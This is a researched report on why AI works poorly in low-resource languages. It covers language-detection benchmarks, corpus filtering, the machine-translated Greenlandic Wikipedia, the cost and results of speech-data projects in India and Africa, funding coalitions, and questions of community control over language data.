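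The finished test has 373,230 lines in 109 languages and language varieties. Only about an eighth of the lines had more than one annotator, but the annotators gave different labels to just 3.2% of those.

The researchers tested eight detectors and scored them out of 100 using F1, which combines precision and recall. Precision is the share of lines labeled as a given language that are actually in it, and recall is the share of lines in that language that the detector finds.

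| Detector | Test languages it has labels for | F1 on those languages | F1 on all 109 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLD2 | 68 | 79.3 | 49.5 |
| fastText (NLLB version) | 74 | 72.6 | 49.3 |
| GlotLID | 96 | 68.6 | 60.4 |
| OpenLID-v2 | 76 | 68.0 | 47.4 |
| CLD3 | 55 | 66.2 | 34.3 |
| Franc | 70 | 61.3 | 39.3 |
| FUN-LangID | 86 | 57.8 | 46.4 |
| AfroLID | 23 | 43.5 | 9.2 |

CLD2 performs best on the languages it supports but scores zero on the other 41. GlotLID covers more languages and scores higher overall.

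GlotLID's score of 68.6 is far below its 96.5 on a standard test of translated sentences and 93.0 on Bible text. Web text is harder because it is full of names, menus and fragments. For example, Common Crawl reports that one detector labelled an English reference to a Nigerian news article as Dagbani, a language of Ghana. A list of French headings for rating holiday accommodation was labelled as Maltese.

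However, part of the drop comes from how the test works. Every language counts equally, although 31 of the 109 have fewer than 100 lines and Polish has only one. A detector that recognises the Polish line but also labels nine other lines as Polish gets a Polish F1 of 18. Some reasonable answers also count as wrong. For example, Swahili lines are labelled with one of two codes, so a detector that always uses the same code is marked wrong on lines labelled with the other.

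The volunteers' labels aren't always right either. One of ten examples of GlotLID's mistakes is a headline about China's treatment of the Uyghurs, which the test lists as Uzbek and GlotLID labelled as Uyghur. GlotLID was probably correct, because the headline spells China "Xitay", as Uyghur does in Latin letters, whereas the Uzbek spelling is "Xitoy".

The choice of documents may make language detectors look better than they are. Existing detectors selected the documents, so text that none of them recognised was unlikely to reach the volunteers. Some people who came to the project's annotation events could do little because there were so few documents in their language.

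Ortiz Suarez and colleagues also compared seven of the detectors on 76 languages that all seven support, using CommonLID and five other test sets combined. GlotLID scored 91.6, CLD2 84.7 and CLD3 61.6. CLD2 was about 14 times as fast as GlotLID, which matters when a crawl has billions of pages.

Large language models were no better. On a smaller sample, GPT-5 scored 91.8 against GlotLID's 93.5 in the 76 shared languages, but 66.6 against 90.6 in African languages. Newer models may have closed that gap, but running one on every page of a crawl would cost far more than running a small detector.

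### How English fills a rare language's file

A detector can be right almost every time and still produce a useless corpus for a rare language. Suppose a crawl contains a billion English pages and 10,000 pages in the rare language. The detector finds 99% of the rare pages, or 9,900. It also mistakes a small share of the English pages for the rare language, and the result depends on how small that share is:

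| English pages mislabelled (%) | English pages in the file | Correct pages in the file | Share of the file that is correct (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1,000,000 | 9,900 | 1 |
| 0.01 | 100,000 | 9,900 | 9 |
| 0.001 | 10,000 | 9,900 | 50 |
| 0.0001 | 1,000 | 9,900 | 91 |

The detector mislabels only 0.01% of English pages, yet the 100,000 pages it mislabels make up 91% of the file. The same detector would work very well for a language with 10 million pages, because those English pages would make up only 1% of the file.

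*Language ID in the Wild* gives the general formula for the share of pages labelled as a language that are actually in it. If the language makes up a share *x* of all pages, and the detector has recall *r* and false-positive rate *f*, the correct share is *xr* / (*xr* + (1 − *x*)*f*). When *x* is very small, most of the labelled pages are false positives unless *f* is even smaller.

This also makes the smallest numbers in Common Crawl's language table doubtful. CLD2 labelled 0.0009% of pages in the September 2025 crawl as Kalaallisut, the main language of Greenland. In a crawl of two billion pages, that would be 18,000 pages. If CLD2 wrongly labelled one page in every 100,000 as Kalaallisut, that would produce 20,000 false matches. The real error rate may be much lower, since Kalaallisut's very long words look little like those of most other languages. But it is impossible to tell from the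 percentage alone how many of the pages are really in Kalaallisut.

A language detector built by Google researchers, covering 224 languages, had a median F1 of 96.8 on clean text. But when people who knew the languages, or closely related ones, checked samples of what it had collected from the web, only about 5% of the sentences for the median language were in the right language.

Other text can be mistaken for a language even when that language has its own script. The collection for Dhivehi, the language of the Maldives, was almost 99% correct, but the Cherokee collection was only 16% correct because people use Cherokee letters that resemble Latin ones to decorate English text. Half of the Oromo collection consisted of English sentences that contained the word "essay" at least three times, because some of the letter sequences in "essay" are very common in Oromo.

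Simple word lists helped in some languages. When the researchers kept only sentences in which at least 20% of the words were on a list of known words, the share of sentences in the right language rose from 5% to 78% for Oromo and from 2% to 86% for Aymara, a language of the Andes. Swiss German stayed at 2%, presumably because it shares many words with standard German. A larger neural detector raised it to 16%, still far too low for a usable corpus.

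Several widely used datasets had similar problems. For *Quality at a Glance*, Kreutzer, Caswell and colleagues (2021) checked samples from 205 single-language corpora in five public datasets, including OSCAR and mC4. They report that at least 15 of the corpora contained no usable text, and that in many others less than half of the sentences were acceptable. They could find such problems even in languages they did not speak well, so a quick look before release would have caught many of them. Newer datasets have since largely replaced the ones they checked, and developers now check small languages more carefully.

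### Adapting the filters

After identifying each page's language, developers remove pages with low confidence scores and pages that appear to be of low quality. Earlier datasets usually applied the same rules to every language. For example, mC4 kept a page only if the language detector's confidence was at least 70%. This rule removes a larger share of pages in languages with close relatives, because the detector's confidence rarely reaches 70% for them.

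For FineWeb2, Penedo and colleagues set a separate threshold for each language at one standard deviation below its median confidence score, but always between 0.3 and 0.9. A threshold of around 0.3 worked best for Swahili, and it removed almost 65% of the pages labelled as Swahili. A threshold of 0.7 would have removed even more.

They also adapted the quality rules, because a filter that rejects pages with unusually short words may work for English but would discard normal Chinese text. One of their methods measures what fraction of English text a rule removes, then sets the threshold that removes the same fraction in another language. To choose among these methods, they trained 207 small models in nine languages and compared the results.

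These methods need a sample of normal text in each language, and for many rules the sample was Wikipedia. One filter requires each page to contain at least two of the language's most common words. Some Wikipedia editions contained so much English that many of the "common words" were English, and the researchers had to correct the lists.

They also dealt with the kind of contamination that Google had found. In roughly a third of the languages, more than 10% of the documents contained none of the words that distinguish the language from others. In some cases, over 90% of a small language's file was actually in a larger related language. The researchers removed documents without any distinctive words, unless the web address pointed to the right language, for instance by including its name. In checks on three small languages, precision improved by up to almost 30%.

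Models trained on FineWeb2 outperformed models trained on earlier multilingual datasets in 11 of 14 languages, though some datasets that specialists built for a single language were better still. The 14 languages include Swahili and Telugu, but most languages in FineWeb2 are much smaller than any of the 14, so the comparison is only indirect evidence that the method works for these smaller languages.

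Some text is lost before any of these adjustments. FineWeb2 consists of pages that an English detector had rejected, so a page in Nigerian Pidgin that the detector accepted as English was left out before it could be labelled correctly.

Detectors are also biased by their training text. For many languages, GlotLID's only clean training text was the Bible, and Ortiz Suarez and colleagues note that the detector tends to favour religious text when sorting web pages. A Bible site is therefore more likely to be labelled correctly than a football blog in the same language. Penedo and colleagues acknowledge that Bible and Wikipedia pages dominate most of FineWeb2's smaller collections partly because little else exists and partly because the detector recognises them better.

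### How often a model sees the text

Some of the text that survives filtering counts more than the rest in training. Penedo and colleagues repeated some pages up to ten times, depending on how often their filters had rejected pages with the same original number of copies. In French, pages with no other copies and pages with very many copies failed the filters more often than average, so those that passed appear only once.

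Developers also decide how to divide training between languages. If they sampled text in proportion to its quantity, a small language would almost disappear. A common solution is to raise each language's share to a power below one. Facebook's XLM-R used an exponent of 0.3. Suppose there are only two languages, and one has 1,000 times as much text as the other:

- **Proportional sampling:** the small language gets 1 / 1,001, or 0.1%, of the training text.
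- **Exponent of 0.3:** the ratio falls from 1,000 to 1,000^0.3 ≈ 7.9, so the small language gets 1 / 8.9, or about 11%.

The model is then trained on each sentence in the small language about 126 times as often as on each sentence in the large one. In 2023, Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues found that repeating text up to about four times was almost as good as having new text, but further repeats helped less and less. Giving a language a larger share of training is therefore a poor substitute for finding more text in it.

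### The Greenlandic Wikipedia

Filters can remove many pages of menus or garbled code, but bad machine translation is harder to detect because it looks like ordinary prose. It can make up a large part of the available text in a small language.

Kalaallisut, usually called Greenlandic, has 50,000 to 60,000 speakers. Eurac Research's *Greenland* describes how people who did not speak the language used machine translation to fill much of its Wikipedia. Kenneth Wehr, who tried to rescue the site, found that many pages looked like Greenlandic only to people who could not read it. The articles contained grammatical errors, meaningless words and absurd claims.

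Such pages can make later translation systems worse:

1. A translation system with little Greenlandic training data produces bad Greenlandic.
2. Somebody who cannot judge the result publishes it on Wikipedia.
3. Developers collect the article, often treating Wikipedia as one of their cleaner sources.
4. The next system learns from the errors and produces more of them.

A few thousand bad articles would hardly matter among billions of English pages, but Wikipedia could be one of the largest collections of Greenlandic text online. A bad edition can also do indirect damage when developers use Wikipedia to set their filters, as Penedo and colleagues did, because the filters may then accept text with similar errors and reject better writing. How much the Greenlandic articles have harmed later AI models is unknown.

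Wikimedia's Language Committee accepted a proposal to close the Greenlandic Wikipedia on 12 September 2025. According to *Closure of Greenlandic Wikipedia*, only one or two Greenlandic users had contributed in two decades, and a single active administrator had to find and delete nonsense. The committee feared the site would harm the language. It decided to move any remaining content to the Incubator, where volunteers develop new Wikipedia editions, so that Greenlandic speakers could start again.

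The closure prevents new bad articles on the site, but old ones remain in existing datasets. FineWeb2's crawls end in April 2024, well before the decision, so developers who want to avoid those articles have to filter them out themselves.

Official status evidently did not give Greenlandic enough volunteer Wikipedia writers. Eurac Research notes that Danish is the main teaching language in upper secondary school and still dominates the administration, while the university uses mostly Danish and English. Many of the people best prepared to write encyclopedia articles have therefore had little practice writing about academic subjects in Greenlandic. With such a small population, though, any Wikipedia would have struggled to find editors.

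### Unwritten text and missed text

Better crawlers and detectors can only recover text that somebody has put online. Stanford HAI's *How Can AI Support Language Digitization and Digital Inclusion?* estimates that more than 6,000 of the world's roughly 7,000 languages lack support on mainstream devices and software. Many of their speakers have never been able to type much in them, so there may be very little online text to recover.

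A rough calculation for Amharic, a larger language, suggests that better collection would close little of its gap with Dutch. FineWeb2 has 240 million words of Amharic. If a perfect system found 20 times as much, the advantage that Google's crawl had over CCNet, the total would be 4.8 billion words, or about 140 per speaker. Dutch already has 3,100 per speaker. A factor of 20 is probably too generous, because FineWeb2 searched much more of the web than CCNet did. Most of the difference between Amharic and Dutch therefore seems to come from how much people have published.

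Better collection could probably still recover a great deal of text in languages with a larger presence online, such as Arabic and Romanian, because newspapers, government offices and millions of ordinary people publish in them.

The Web Languages Project could provide a more direct test. For each language, researchers could check how many of the submitted addresses Common Crawl had collected before speakers submitted them. If it had most of them, better crawling would probably add little, and the language would mainly need more people to write in it. If most were new, finding more sites would be the easier place to start.

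## Proposed remedies and what they have achieved

Most proposals for helping low-resource languages would increase the supply of text and recordings. Others would get AI companies to do more with existing data. Funders have spent heavily on a few of these ideas, while hardly anyone has tried some of the others.

### Which remedy fits which problem

*Mind the (Language) Gap* (2025), a white paper from Stanford University's AI institute, HAI, recommends that funders pay for research and computing in low-resource languages, that researchers work directly with speakers, who might co-own the results, and that governments support fair rules for owning data. Okolo and Tano (2024), in *Closing the gap*, want more of the money to go to small local groups such as Ghana NLP and Masakhane, a network of African language researchers. They argue that investors have neglected them in the mistaken belief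 that large companies' translation tools have made the groups redundant. In the CEPA article, Schlaepfer also wants governments to open up material held by archives, public broadcasters and cultural institutions.

The table matches the main proposals to the problem each one addresses.

| What is missing | Remedy | Who proposes it |
|---|---|---|
| Official text | A legal duty to publish in the language | Spain, for Catalan, Basque and Galician in the EU |
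| Access to existing material | Opening state and broadcast archives | Schlaepfer, for CEPA |
| Money, staff and computers | Public grants and subsidised computing | Stanford HAI |
| Recordings and annotated data | Paying people to produce them | Gates Foundation, Google |
| A commercial reason to add the language | Conditions in government purchasing | Schlaepfer, for CEPA |
| Knowledge of how well models work | Tests that developers have to use | Gates Foundation and its partners |

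A legal duty to publish in a language is the remedy with the best evidence, and the growth of Irish legal text in the EU is the clearest example. But such a duty is expensive and needs a government willing to ask for it, which most of the languages with the least text do not have.

Opening an existing archive is cheaper than making new recordings because somebody has already paid for the material. The Indian research group AI4Bharat built a speech collection called Shrutilipi by matching All India Radio's news bulletins with their scripts. *VAANI* (Pulikodan, Singh and colleagues, 2026) lists it at 6,457 hours in 12 languages. All 12 are among the 22 languages listed in India's constitution, and the speakers are newsreaders. This approach can't help languages that have never had a broadcaster, because they have no such archive.

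Grants can pay for the people and machines that turn data into working software. Devex reports that one lesson from $5 million in AI grants that the Gates Foundation announced in 2023 was that computing capacity and skilled staff were in short supply. The foundation has since given Masakhane $4,998,785 over 40 months to build models and tools for a billion people who mainly speak African languages, according to the Gates Foundation's *Masakhane Research Foundation* (2025). That is half a cent per person over the whole grant, compared with almost €9 per speaker per year in Iceland. A large population lowers any per-person figure, but Masakhane also has to divide the money among many languages.

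Purchasing conditions would need little new money, but Schlaepfer gives no example of a government that has tried them with AI models. They would also work much better for large buyers. A company might well improve its model's Odia or Assamese to win a contract with the Indian government, but it could decline to bid if Malawi set a similar condition.

Tests are also cheap. The Gates Foundation's *Makerere University College of Computing and Information Sciences* (2024) records a $249,400 grant to the Ugandan university for a benchmark and guidelines for speech recognition in African languages. A published test lets buyers compare products and shows funders where the worst gaps are. But a company with a poor score in Acholi doesn't have to improve it, and none of these proposals explains who would make developers run the tests.

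### The Gates Foundation's coalition

On 21 September 2026 the Gates Foundation announced a coalition to make AI work in more languages. ABC News' *Gates Foundation launches coalition for more representative language data sets for AI* (2026) reports that it has 60 partners, including Anthropic, Google and the OpenAI Foundation. The members' joint statement, which the Gates Foundation published as *Ensuring AI speaks everyone's language*, sets a goal of enabling an estimated 3.4 billion speakers of underrepresented languages to use AI tools in their own language and voice within five years.

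The partners plan to work on four things:

- open data that any developer can use
- tests that measure progress towards the goal
- models and applications built with the data
- safe ways of reaching people, with protection for privacy, consent and communities' control of their data

The coalition's goal has no minimum score. People can already "use" a chatbot in Hausa, even if its answers are clumsy, so the coalition could claim success without much improvement unless it defines what counts as good enough.

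The coalition's figure of 3.4 billion people is twice Keenable's rough estimate of how many people natively speak languages with less than 0.1% of Common Crawl's pages. It therefore probably includes speakers of some better-supported languages, such as Hindi, or second-language speakers. Either way, the coalition could reach most of the 3.4 billion by covering a few dozen large languages.

When the coalition launched, its members were still working out how it would be governed, Mark Suzman, the foundation's chief executive, told the Associated Press. A secretariat will track what each partner has promised, and the foundation may encourage partners to fill the larger gaps. Since many partners already had language projects, it will be hard to tell how much of their later work resulted from the coalition. Meta is not listed as a partner, despite its own work on speech recognition.

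A week before the launch, the foundation committed $1 billion to AI for health, education and small farmers. This is a separate commitment, not a budget for language data, although some reports mention the two announcements together. The joint statement includes no budget.

### What an hour of speech costs

Google funds Project Vaani, which the Indian Institute of Science and the technology centre ARTPARK have run since December 2022. The project aims to record about 200 hours of speech in every district of India. Local coordinators recruit at least 800 people per district and ask them to describe photographs in the language they speak at home. Nobody may contribute more than 15 minutes.

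The photographs solve a problem in RESPIN, an earlier project at the institute in which people read sentences aloud. Kernel's *Our Languages, Our Data* (2023) gives the example of Kishanganj, a district in Bihar where older people spoke the local language best but many could not read. Younger people could read, but their speech often showed the influence of Hindi or Bhojpuri.

Vaani had reached about a fifth of its main target by March 2026. The results in the table come from Pulikodan and colleagues, and the targets come from Hugging Face's *HuggingFace, IISc partner to supercharge model building on India's diverse languages*.

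| | Target | Released | Share of target (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hours of speech | 150,000 | 31,270 | 21 |
| Transcribed hours | 15,000 | 2,067 | 14 |
| Speakers | 1,000,000 | 158,441 | 16 |
| Districts | 773 | 165 | 21 |

The released recordings cover 109 languages and dialects and have a Creative Commons licence that allows commercial use. Selecting by district has brought in languages that a list based on official status would have missed. The state-by-state figures in Project Vaani's *Capturing the language landscape for an inclusive digital India* add up to about 490 hours of Bhojpuri and 480 of Chakma, neither of which is on the constitution's list.

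The same figures include only about two hours of Bhili, which has over 10 million speakers. The project has not yet reached the districts where Bhili is strongest, and some Bhili speakers elsewhere may have chosen to speak Hindi, which accounts for nearly half of all the recordings. A method that lets speakers choose the language will record a lot of whichever language they think the person recording them wants to hear.

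African Next Voices took the more conventional approach of choosing its languages in advance. In September 2025 it released 9,000 hours of speech in 18 languages of Kenya, Nigeria and South Africa, according to Semafor's *Researchers work to bridge AI language gap in Africa* (2025). Digital Watch's *New project expands AI access for African languages* puts the Gates Foundation's grant at $2.2 million, or $244 per hour. The full cost was higher because Meta also contributed (Marivate, Adebara and Wanzare, 2025).

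The only available cost estimate for Vaani is $30 million to $40 million over three years, from Sakshi Education's *Project Vaani*, a summary for exam candidates. That is $200 to $267 per hour for the target of 150,000 hours. The estimate is weak evidence, and it dates from before the project fell behind its three-year schedule.

The two costs per hour are similar but cover different work. Vaani plans to transcribe only a tenth of its recordings, while African Next Voices has transcripts for most of its Kenyan and South African speech. An hour of transcribed speech is much more useful for building a speech recogniser, because developers can compare the model's output with the transcript.

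Pay rates in Kenya suggest why so much speech remains untranscribed. In *AfriVoices-KE*, Wanzare, Amol and colleagues (2026) paid speakers about $16 for each hour of approved recordings and transcribers about $38 an hour. Speakers' pay was about 7% of the project's average cost per hour, and the rest went on items such as transcription, checking, travel, software and staff.

Read speech is not necessarily cheaper. An hour of it required 800 to 1,000 sentences, and the Kenyan team paid about 8 cents for each one that somebody had to write or translate. If each sentence is read only once, the text for an hour of speech costs roughly $62 to $77, about four times what the reader earns. A team working in a language with plenty of text can avoid most of that expense, so a shortage of text also makes speech data more expensive.

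The Kenyan collection has 3,005 hours of recordings in Dholuo, Kikuyu, Kalenjin, Maasai and Somali, under the same type of licence as Vaani. Farming and food are its largest subject. But 64% of the contributors had been to college or university, and only 2.6% had no more than primary schooling. The project also struggled to recruit people over 50. The recordings may so be a poor match for the older, less educated farmers who would benefit most from a spoken advice service.

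LINGUA Africa is a newer programme and has no results yet. Microsoft, the Gates Foundation, Google.org and the Masakhane African Languages Hub launched it in May 2026. *Microsoft, Partners Launch $1 Million+ ‘LINGUA Africa Open Call’ Initiative* (Aimuengheuwa, 2026) reports funding of more than $1 million. The Hub received over 800 applications. Microsoft's *LINGUA Africa Open Call* lists the 26 winners, whose projects cover more than 50 languages in 47 countries.

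Vota (2026), in *Apply Now*, gives the maximum grants:

| Type of project | Cash | Computing credits |
|---|---|---|
| Data | $50,000 | $50,000 |
| Models and tools | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| Applications in a sector such as health | $250,000 | $400,000 |

All projects have to release some openly licensed material. At $244 an hour, the largest data grant would pay for about 205 hours of speech, enough to help one language substantially but not several.

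In January 2026, the Masakhane Hub invited proposals for datasets in 50 African languages. HapaKenya's *Masakhane Hub launches landmark funding initiative to scale AI* (2026) names British and Canadian public bodies among the funders. Togo's government is trying to spend less by asking citizens to contribute texts, recordings and translations, as Barker reports in *Africa's AI challenge* (2026). Similar appeals have worked in Iceland and among Kabyle speakers, but both had unusually committed volunteers.

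### Does new data improve the models?

The best before-and-after evidence comes from the South African part of African Next Voices. In *Swivuriso*, Marivate, Olaleye and colleagues (2025) present about 3,000 hours of speech in seven languages, under the same licence as the Kenyan part. They tested Whisper, OpenAI's open speech recogniser, before and after training it on the new recordings.

Word error rate is the number of wrong, missing and added words divided by the number of words spoken. The software's rate fell from 223% to 13% in Setswana and from 190% to 12% in Xitsonga, so it went from useless to getting about seven words in eight right. A rate can exceed 100% because a model may add words that nobody spoke, which Whisper often does in languages that were rare in its training data.

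These scores slightly overstate the model's accuracy, because the test recordings came from the same project as the training recordings, though from different speakers. The researchers therefore also tested two versions of Whisper, each on recordings from the collection used to train the other. One version was trained on the new recordings and the other on NCHLT, a collection of read speech that South Africa's government paid for in the early 2010s.

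| Training data | Error rate on new recordings (%) | Error rate on NCHLT (%) |
|---|---|---|
| New recordings | 24 | 29 |
| NCHLT | 71 | 14 |

The version trained on NCHLT did very well on speech similar to its training data but got most words wrong when people spoke freely. The version trained on the new recordings handled both. Part of its advantage may come from training on more speech, since the new clips are several times longer and both versions apparently trained on the same number of clips. Still, a 71% error rate is a bad result for a corpus that had been one of the main resources for these languages for a decade.

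Marivate and colleagues also varied the amount of training data. The table shows word error rates for four of the seven languages.

| Language | 50 hours (%) | 150 hours (%) | 250 hours (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| isiXhosa | 39.6 | 26.1 | 24.2 |
| isiZulu | 31.7 | 23.0 | 22.8 |
| Xitsonga | 24.6 | 17.4 | 12.7 |
| Tshivenda | 17.6 | 13.9 | 14.0 |

Increasing the training recordings from 50 to 150 hours cut the error rate by an average of 7.3 percentage points across the seven languages. Another 100 hours cut it by only 1.8 points. Each model was trained on its recordings in a single pass, so models with more hours also trained for longer, which may explain some of the improvement.

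If the pattern holds elsewhere, a funder who can pay for 500 hours of recordings would usually do more good by recording about 150 hours in each of three languages than all 500 in one. Xitsonga is an exception, because its error rate was still falling quickly at 250 hours.

Some of the remaining errors are mistakes in the data. Many of the sentences that the project gave speakers to read aloud came from websites, and a few of the supposed isiZulu sentences were in English. In one case the speaker translated the English into isiZulu while reading. Whisper transcribed the isiZulu correctly, but the test marked it wrong.

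### Can better models replace new data?

Paying for data would make less sense if AI models could soon learn a language from very little of it. There is some evidence of progress toward this. Einarsson's Icelandic models needed far less Icelandic text when they started from an English model, and Meta's speech recognition release covers 1,600 languages, many of which have very little transcribed speech.

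But the Meta project also depended on new recordings. *Omnilingual ASR* (2025) discusses African Next Voices as a source of data created by partners. Meta also supported a fund that helped more than 170 language communities join Common Voice, and paid for new datasets in 11 African languages, including Igala, Serer and Urhobo. The release is better evidence that developers can now achieve a lot with a modest amount of data than that they need none.

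A system can also support a language poorly. Meta reported a character error rate below 10% in 78% of the 1,600 languages, which leaves about 350 that missed even this mark. An error rate near 10% can still mean many wrong words. In the South African experiment, the isiNdebele model with 50 hours of training data got 9.7% of characters wrong but 30.4% of words, because a single wrong letter makes a long word wrong. Such a transcript might be good enough for searching radio archives, but a nurse could not safely rely on it for a patient's symptoms.

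Most tests also use speech that is easier to recognize than everyday conversation. Eight of the 12 speech collections listed in *Benchmarking Automatic Speech Recognition Models for African Languages* (2025) are recordings of people reading aloud. The NCHLT result suggests that a good score on read speech can be quite misleading.

Okolo and Tano cite research finding that Meta exaggerated the quality of its 200-language translation model. The company did not mention that some of its African data was poor or that the model did worse on everyday speech. That model dates from 2022 and newer ones translate much better, but companies still like to advertise the number of languages they support.

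More recent evidence also shows that new data is still needed. In 2026 Pulikodan and colleagues trained three newer models on Vaani recordings in six languages, and every model improved in every language. They also needed Vaani recordings to test the models before and after training in two of the six languages, Chakma and Bhojpuri, because no other public test existed.

Burkert and colleagues' translation tests showed that text models have not closed the gap either. In September 2026, Elizabeth Kelly of Anthropic, which makes some of the strongest models, acknowledged to the Associated Press that its products "lag in many African languages in particular".

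Transfer from related languages helps, but it weakens with distance, even within a single language. When Pulikodan and colleagues trained separate models on Hindi from nine states, each model tended to do better in nearby states than in distant ones. This is a concern for projects that record only one region. *Dealing with the Hard Facts of Low-Resource African NLP* (2025) describes a 612-hour collection of Bambara, the main language of Mali, whose creators stayed fairly close to the capital to keep accents similar. This uniformity makes training easier, but the resulting model will probably struggle with speakers from elsewhere.

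Synthetic text, usually machine-translated from English, is the cheapest substitute for new data. Stanford HAI warns that it may be imprecise and miss cultural context. It works best in languages that already have a fair amount of real text, because a poor translation system produces the kind of nonsense that filled the Greenlandic Wikipedia.

Back-translation avoids part of this problem. Developers use software to translate real text in the small language into English, then train a second system to translate that English back into the original text. The errors are all in the English, so the second system learns to produce sentences that a person wrote. Facebook's Burmese team used this method, but it needed millions of lines of real Burmese to do so.

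Better models therefore change what is worth funding. Plain text is no longer the main shortage for a language with billions of words online, so funders could spend more on tests and specialised material such as medical conversations. A language with hardly any text or recordings still needs both, but it may need only hundreds of hours of speech instead of thousands.

### Which languages should come first?

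Schlaepfer thinks it is unrealistic to call for large investments in thousands of languages, and wants policymakers to state openly how they choose which ones to invest in. Few projects explain their choices in any detail, but the Kenyan team is one that does. It wanted to represent each of the country's major language families and reach as many speakers as possible, so it recorded Maasai, with about 2 million speakers, as well as Kikuyu, with 8 million.

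Choosing the languages with the most speakers is simple and spreads the fixed cost over the most people. African Next Voices as a whole largely follows this rule, since it aims to cover up to 20 of Africa's most spoken languages. The weakness is that many speakers of a widely spoken language may already be able to use AI in another language.

Suppose a funder has to choose between two languages:

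| | Language A | Language B |
|---|---|---|
| Speakers | 20 million | 6 million |
| Already comfortable in a well-supported language | 85% | 10% |
| People who depend on support for this language | 3 million | 5.4 million |

Language A has more than three times as many speakers, but Language B has more people with no alternative. Javanese resembles Language A because most of its speakers know Indonesian well. For a funder who wants people to be able to use AI at all, the last row is the better guide. Calculating it requires knowing how well people understand their second language, which censuses rarely measure. A funder could commission a survey of this for much less than a large speech collection costs.

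Readiness is another possible criterion. Occhini and colleagues' EQUATE index identified 597 languages that have the foundations for AI development but almost no models. Recording 150 hours in each at African Next Voices' average cost would take about $22 million, less than the low estimate for Vaani. The real cost would probably be higher, since many of these languages are harder to reach than Kikuyu or isiZulu. Investing in them would probably produce quick results, but it would pass over languages that lack foundations because institutions have neglected them most.

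Open competitions have a similar bias, because they favour languages with speakers who can write a good application. Five of LINGUA Africa's 26 projects include Swahili, which Wanzare and colleagues call Kenya's best-documented language, with more than 20 datasets. Other winners work on languages that are much less well served, such as Awngi in Ethiopia, so the bias is not overwhelming. Funders could reduce it by reserving some grants for languages without a dataset and helping applicants prepare proposals.

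Endangered languages need a separate budget, because they would almost always lose to larger languages if funders compared them by number of users. One of the LINGUA projects includes Tjwao, a language of Zimbabwe that only a handful of elderly people still speak fluently. Vaani's method would be no use there, because recording 20 speakers for up to 15 minutes each would produce at most five hours of speech. A linguist would instead spend many hours with each speaker, recording stories, conversations and explanations of words. The recordings may never lead to a working speech recogniser, but they could help descendants learn the language. A funder can postpone work on Kikuyu for ten years and still find millions of people to record, but Tjwao may have no fluent speakers left by then.

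## Who controls a community's language data

The Kenyan speakers who recorded for African Next Voices earned about $16 per approved hour. Companies anywhere can now use those recordings in products without paying the speakers again. Critics of such projects see an old pattern, in which outsiders take something valuable from a community, build products with it and keep the profits. They argue for data sovereignty, the principle that a community should decide who may collect, use and profit from data about it or in its language.

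A well-known dispute outside AI concerns Lakota, a Native American language. The Lakota Language Consortium, a non-profit, recorded elders and used the material in dictionaries and textbooks. It claimed the copyright and sold the books, including to Lakota people. In 2022 the council of the Standing Rock Sioux Tribe voted to banish the consortium. The consortium defended the sales as a way to pay for more teaching materials, and some Lakota people worked for and supported it.

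AI companies often earn only modest returns from a small language, so the bigger risk may be to local developers. Tarkowski (2026), in *noodl An experiment in equitable data licensing*, notes that an open licence gives a researcher in Nairobi and a multinational company the same rights, but only the company has the computers and staff to release a product quickly. By the time a local group has a working system, people may already be using the multinational's.

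### Does every language need the same technology?

Bird (2020), in *Decolonising Speech and Language Technology*, doubts that collecting data helps many Indigenous communities, whoever owns it. The usual justification is that researchers record a language, other people turn the recordings into lessons and software, and these help the language survive. After 25 years of such projects, Bird finds little evidence that documentation has played a significant role in saving languages. Whether adults speak the language to children matters much more. Many adults stopped because governments and schools punished its use, and a larger corpus does not undo that.

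The paper also describes a speech scientist who asked a linguist for recordings of a language with translations. The scientist did not want the linguist's transcriptions or dictionary, and had no need to meet a speaker, because the research problem was what software could learn without them. Bird himself had built apps for recording endangered languages, and went to Arnhem Land, an Aboriginal region in northern Australia, planning to collect recordings on a larger scale. People there cared more about passing on knowledge to their children than about having everything transcribed.

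In *Local Languages, Third Spaces, and other High-Resource Scenarios*, Bird (2022) rejects the goal of giving every language the same tools. Standardised languages, such as Irish and Zulu, have schools, a written literature and speakers who want the usual software. Local languages are mainly oral, and their speakers often use a contact language, such as Aboriginal English, with outsiders. A speech recogniser for Aboriginal English may therefore be more useful to them than one for the local language they speak only with family and neighbours.

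During the COVID-19 pandemic, Australian authorities told Yolŋu people in Arnhem Land to stand apart from each other, although many lived in overcrowded houses. Yolŋu elders objected that the authorities had bypassed them and ignored how their families live. Even a perfect translation system would have delivered the same unhelpful instruction. Bird also quotes a Canadian researcher, Roland Kuhn, who found that no Indigenous community except the Inuit had shown much interest in machine translation between its ancestral language and English or French. The Inuit exception makes sense because Nunavut's government works in both Inuktitut and English and needs a lot of translation.

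Bird's case is strongest for small communities where almost everyone speaks a second language. It is much weaker for Amharic or Hausa, which have millions of speakers who know no well-supported language. Even in small communities, people may show little interest in a tool because they have never seen one that works in their language. But a funder can find out what people want before paying for hundreds of hours of recordings. They may want help with teaching children or easier access to an old archive.

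### Te Hiku Media

Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in the far north of New Zealand, wanted a speech recogniser for its own purposes and has kept control of the data. The station dates from 1990 and belongs to a network of tribal stations, according to the public radio broadcaster RNZ. By 2017 it had digitised thousands of hours of songs, speeches and interviews with native speakers, but transcribing them by hand was slow and expensive. The IBR's *Teaching the machines to speak* describes how Te Hiku joined with Dragonfly Data Science, a local technology company, to automate the transcription, with money from Ka Hao, a New Zealand fund.

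Te Hiku needed recordings with matching text to train the software, so in 2018 it held a competition in which groups of Māori speakers read sentences aloud through a website. In ten days, about 2,500 people recorded more than 200,000 phrases, totaling over 300 hours of speech. That is twice the 150 hours that brought most of the improvement in Marivate and colleagues' South African tests. Many of these people already knew Te Hiku, which probably helped.

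The partners used the recordings to build Kaituhi, a transcription service. Te Hiku also developed Rongo, a pronunciation app, and Papa Reo, a system that lets other software use its speech recognition over the internet. Early reports put the recogniser's accuracy at 86%. In 2024 NVIDIA, whose software Te Hiku used, reported 92% for Māori and 82% for speech that mixes Māori and English. *Peter-Lucas Jones* (2025), an episode of the podcast Something for the People with Te Hiku's chief executive, puts it at over 90%. If these figures are percentages of words recognised correctly, Te Hiku's recogniser is about as accurate as the retrained Whisper was in Setswana, though the tests were different. Outsiders cannot repeat Te Hiku's tests without its recordings.

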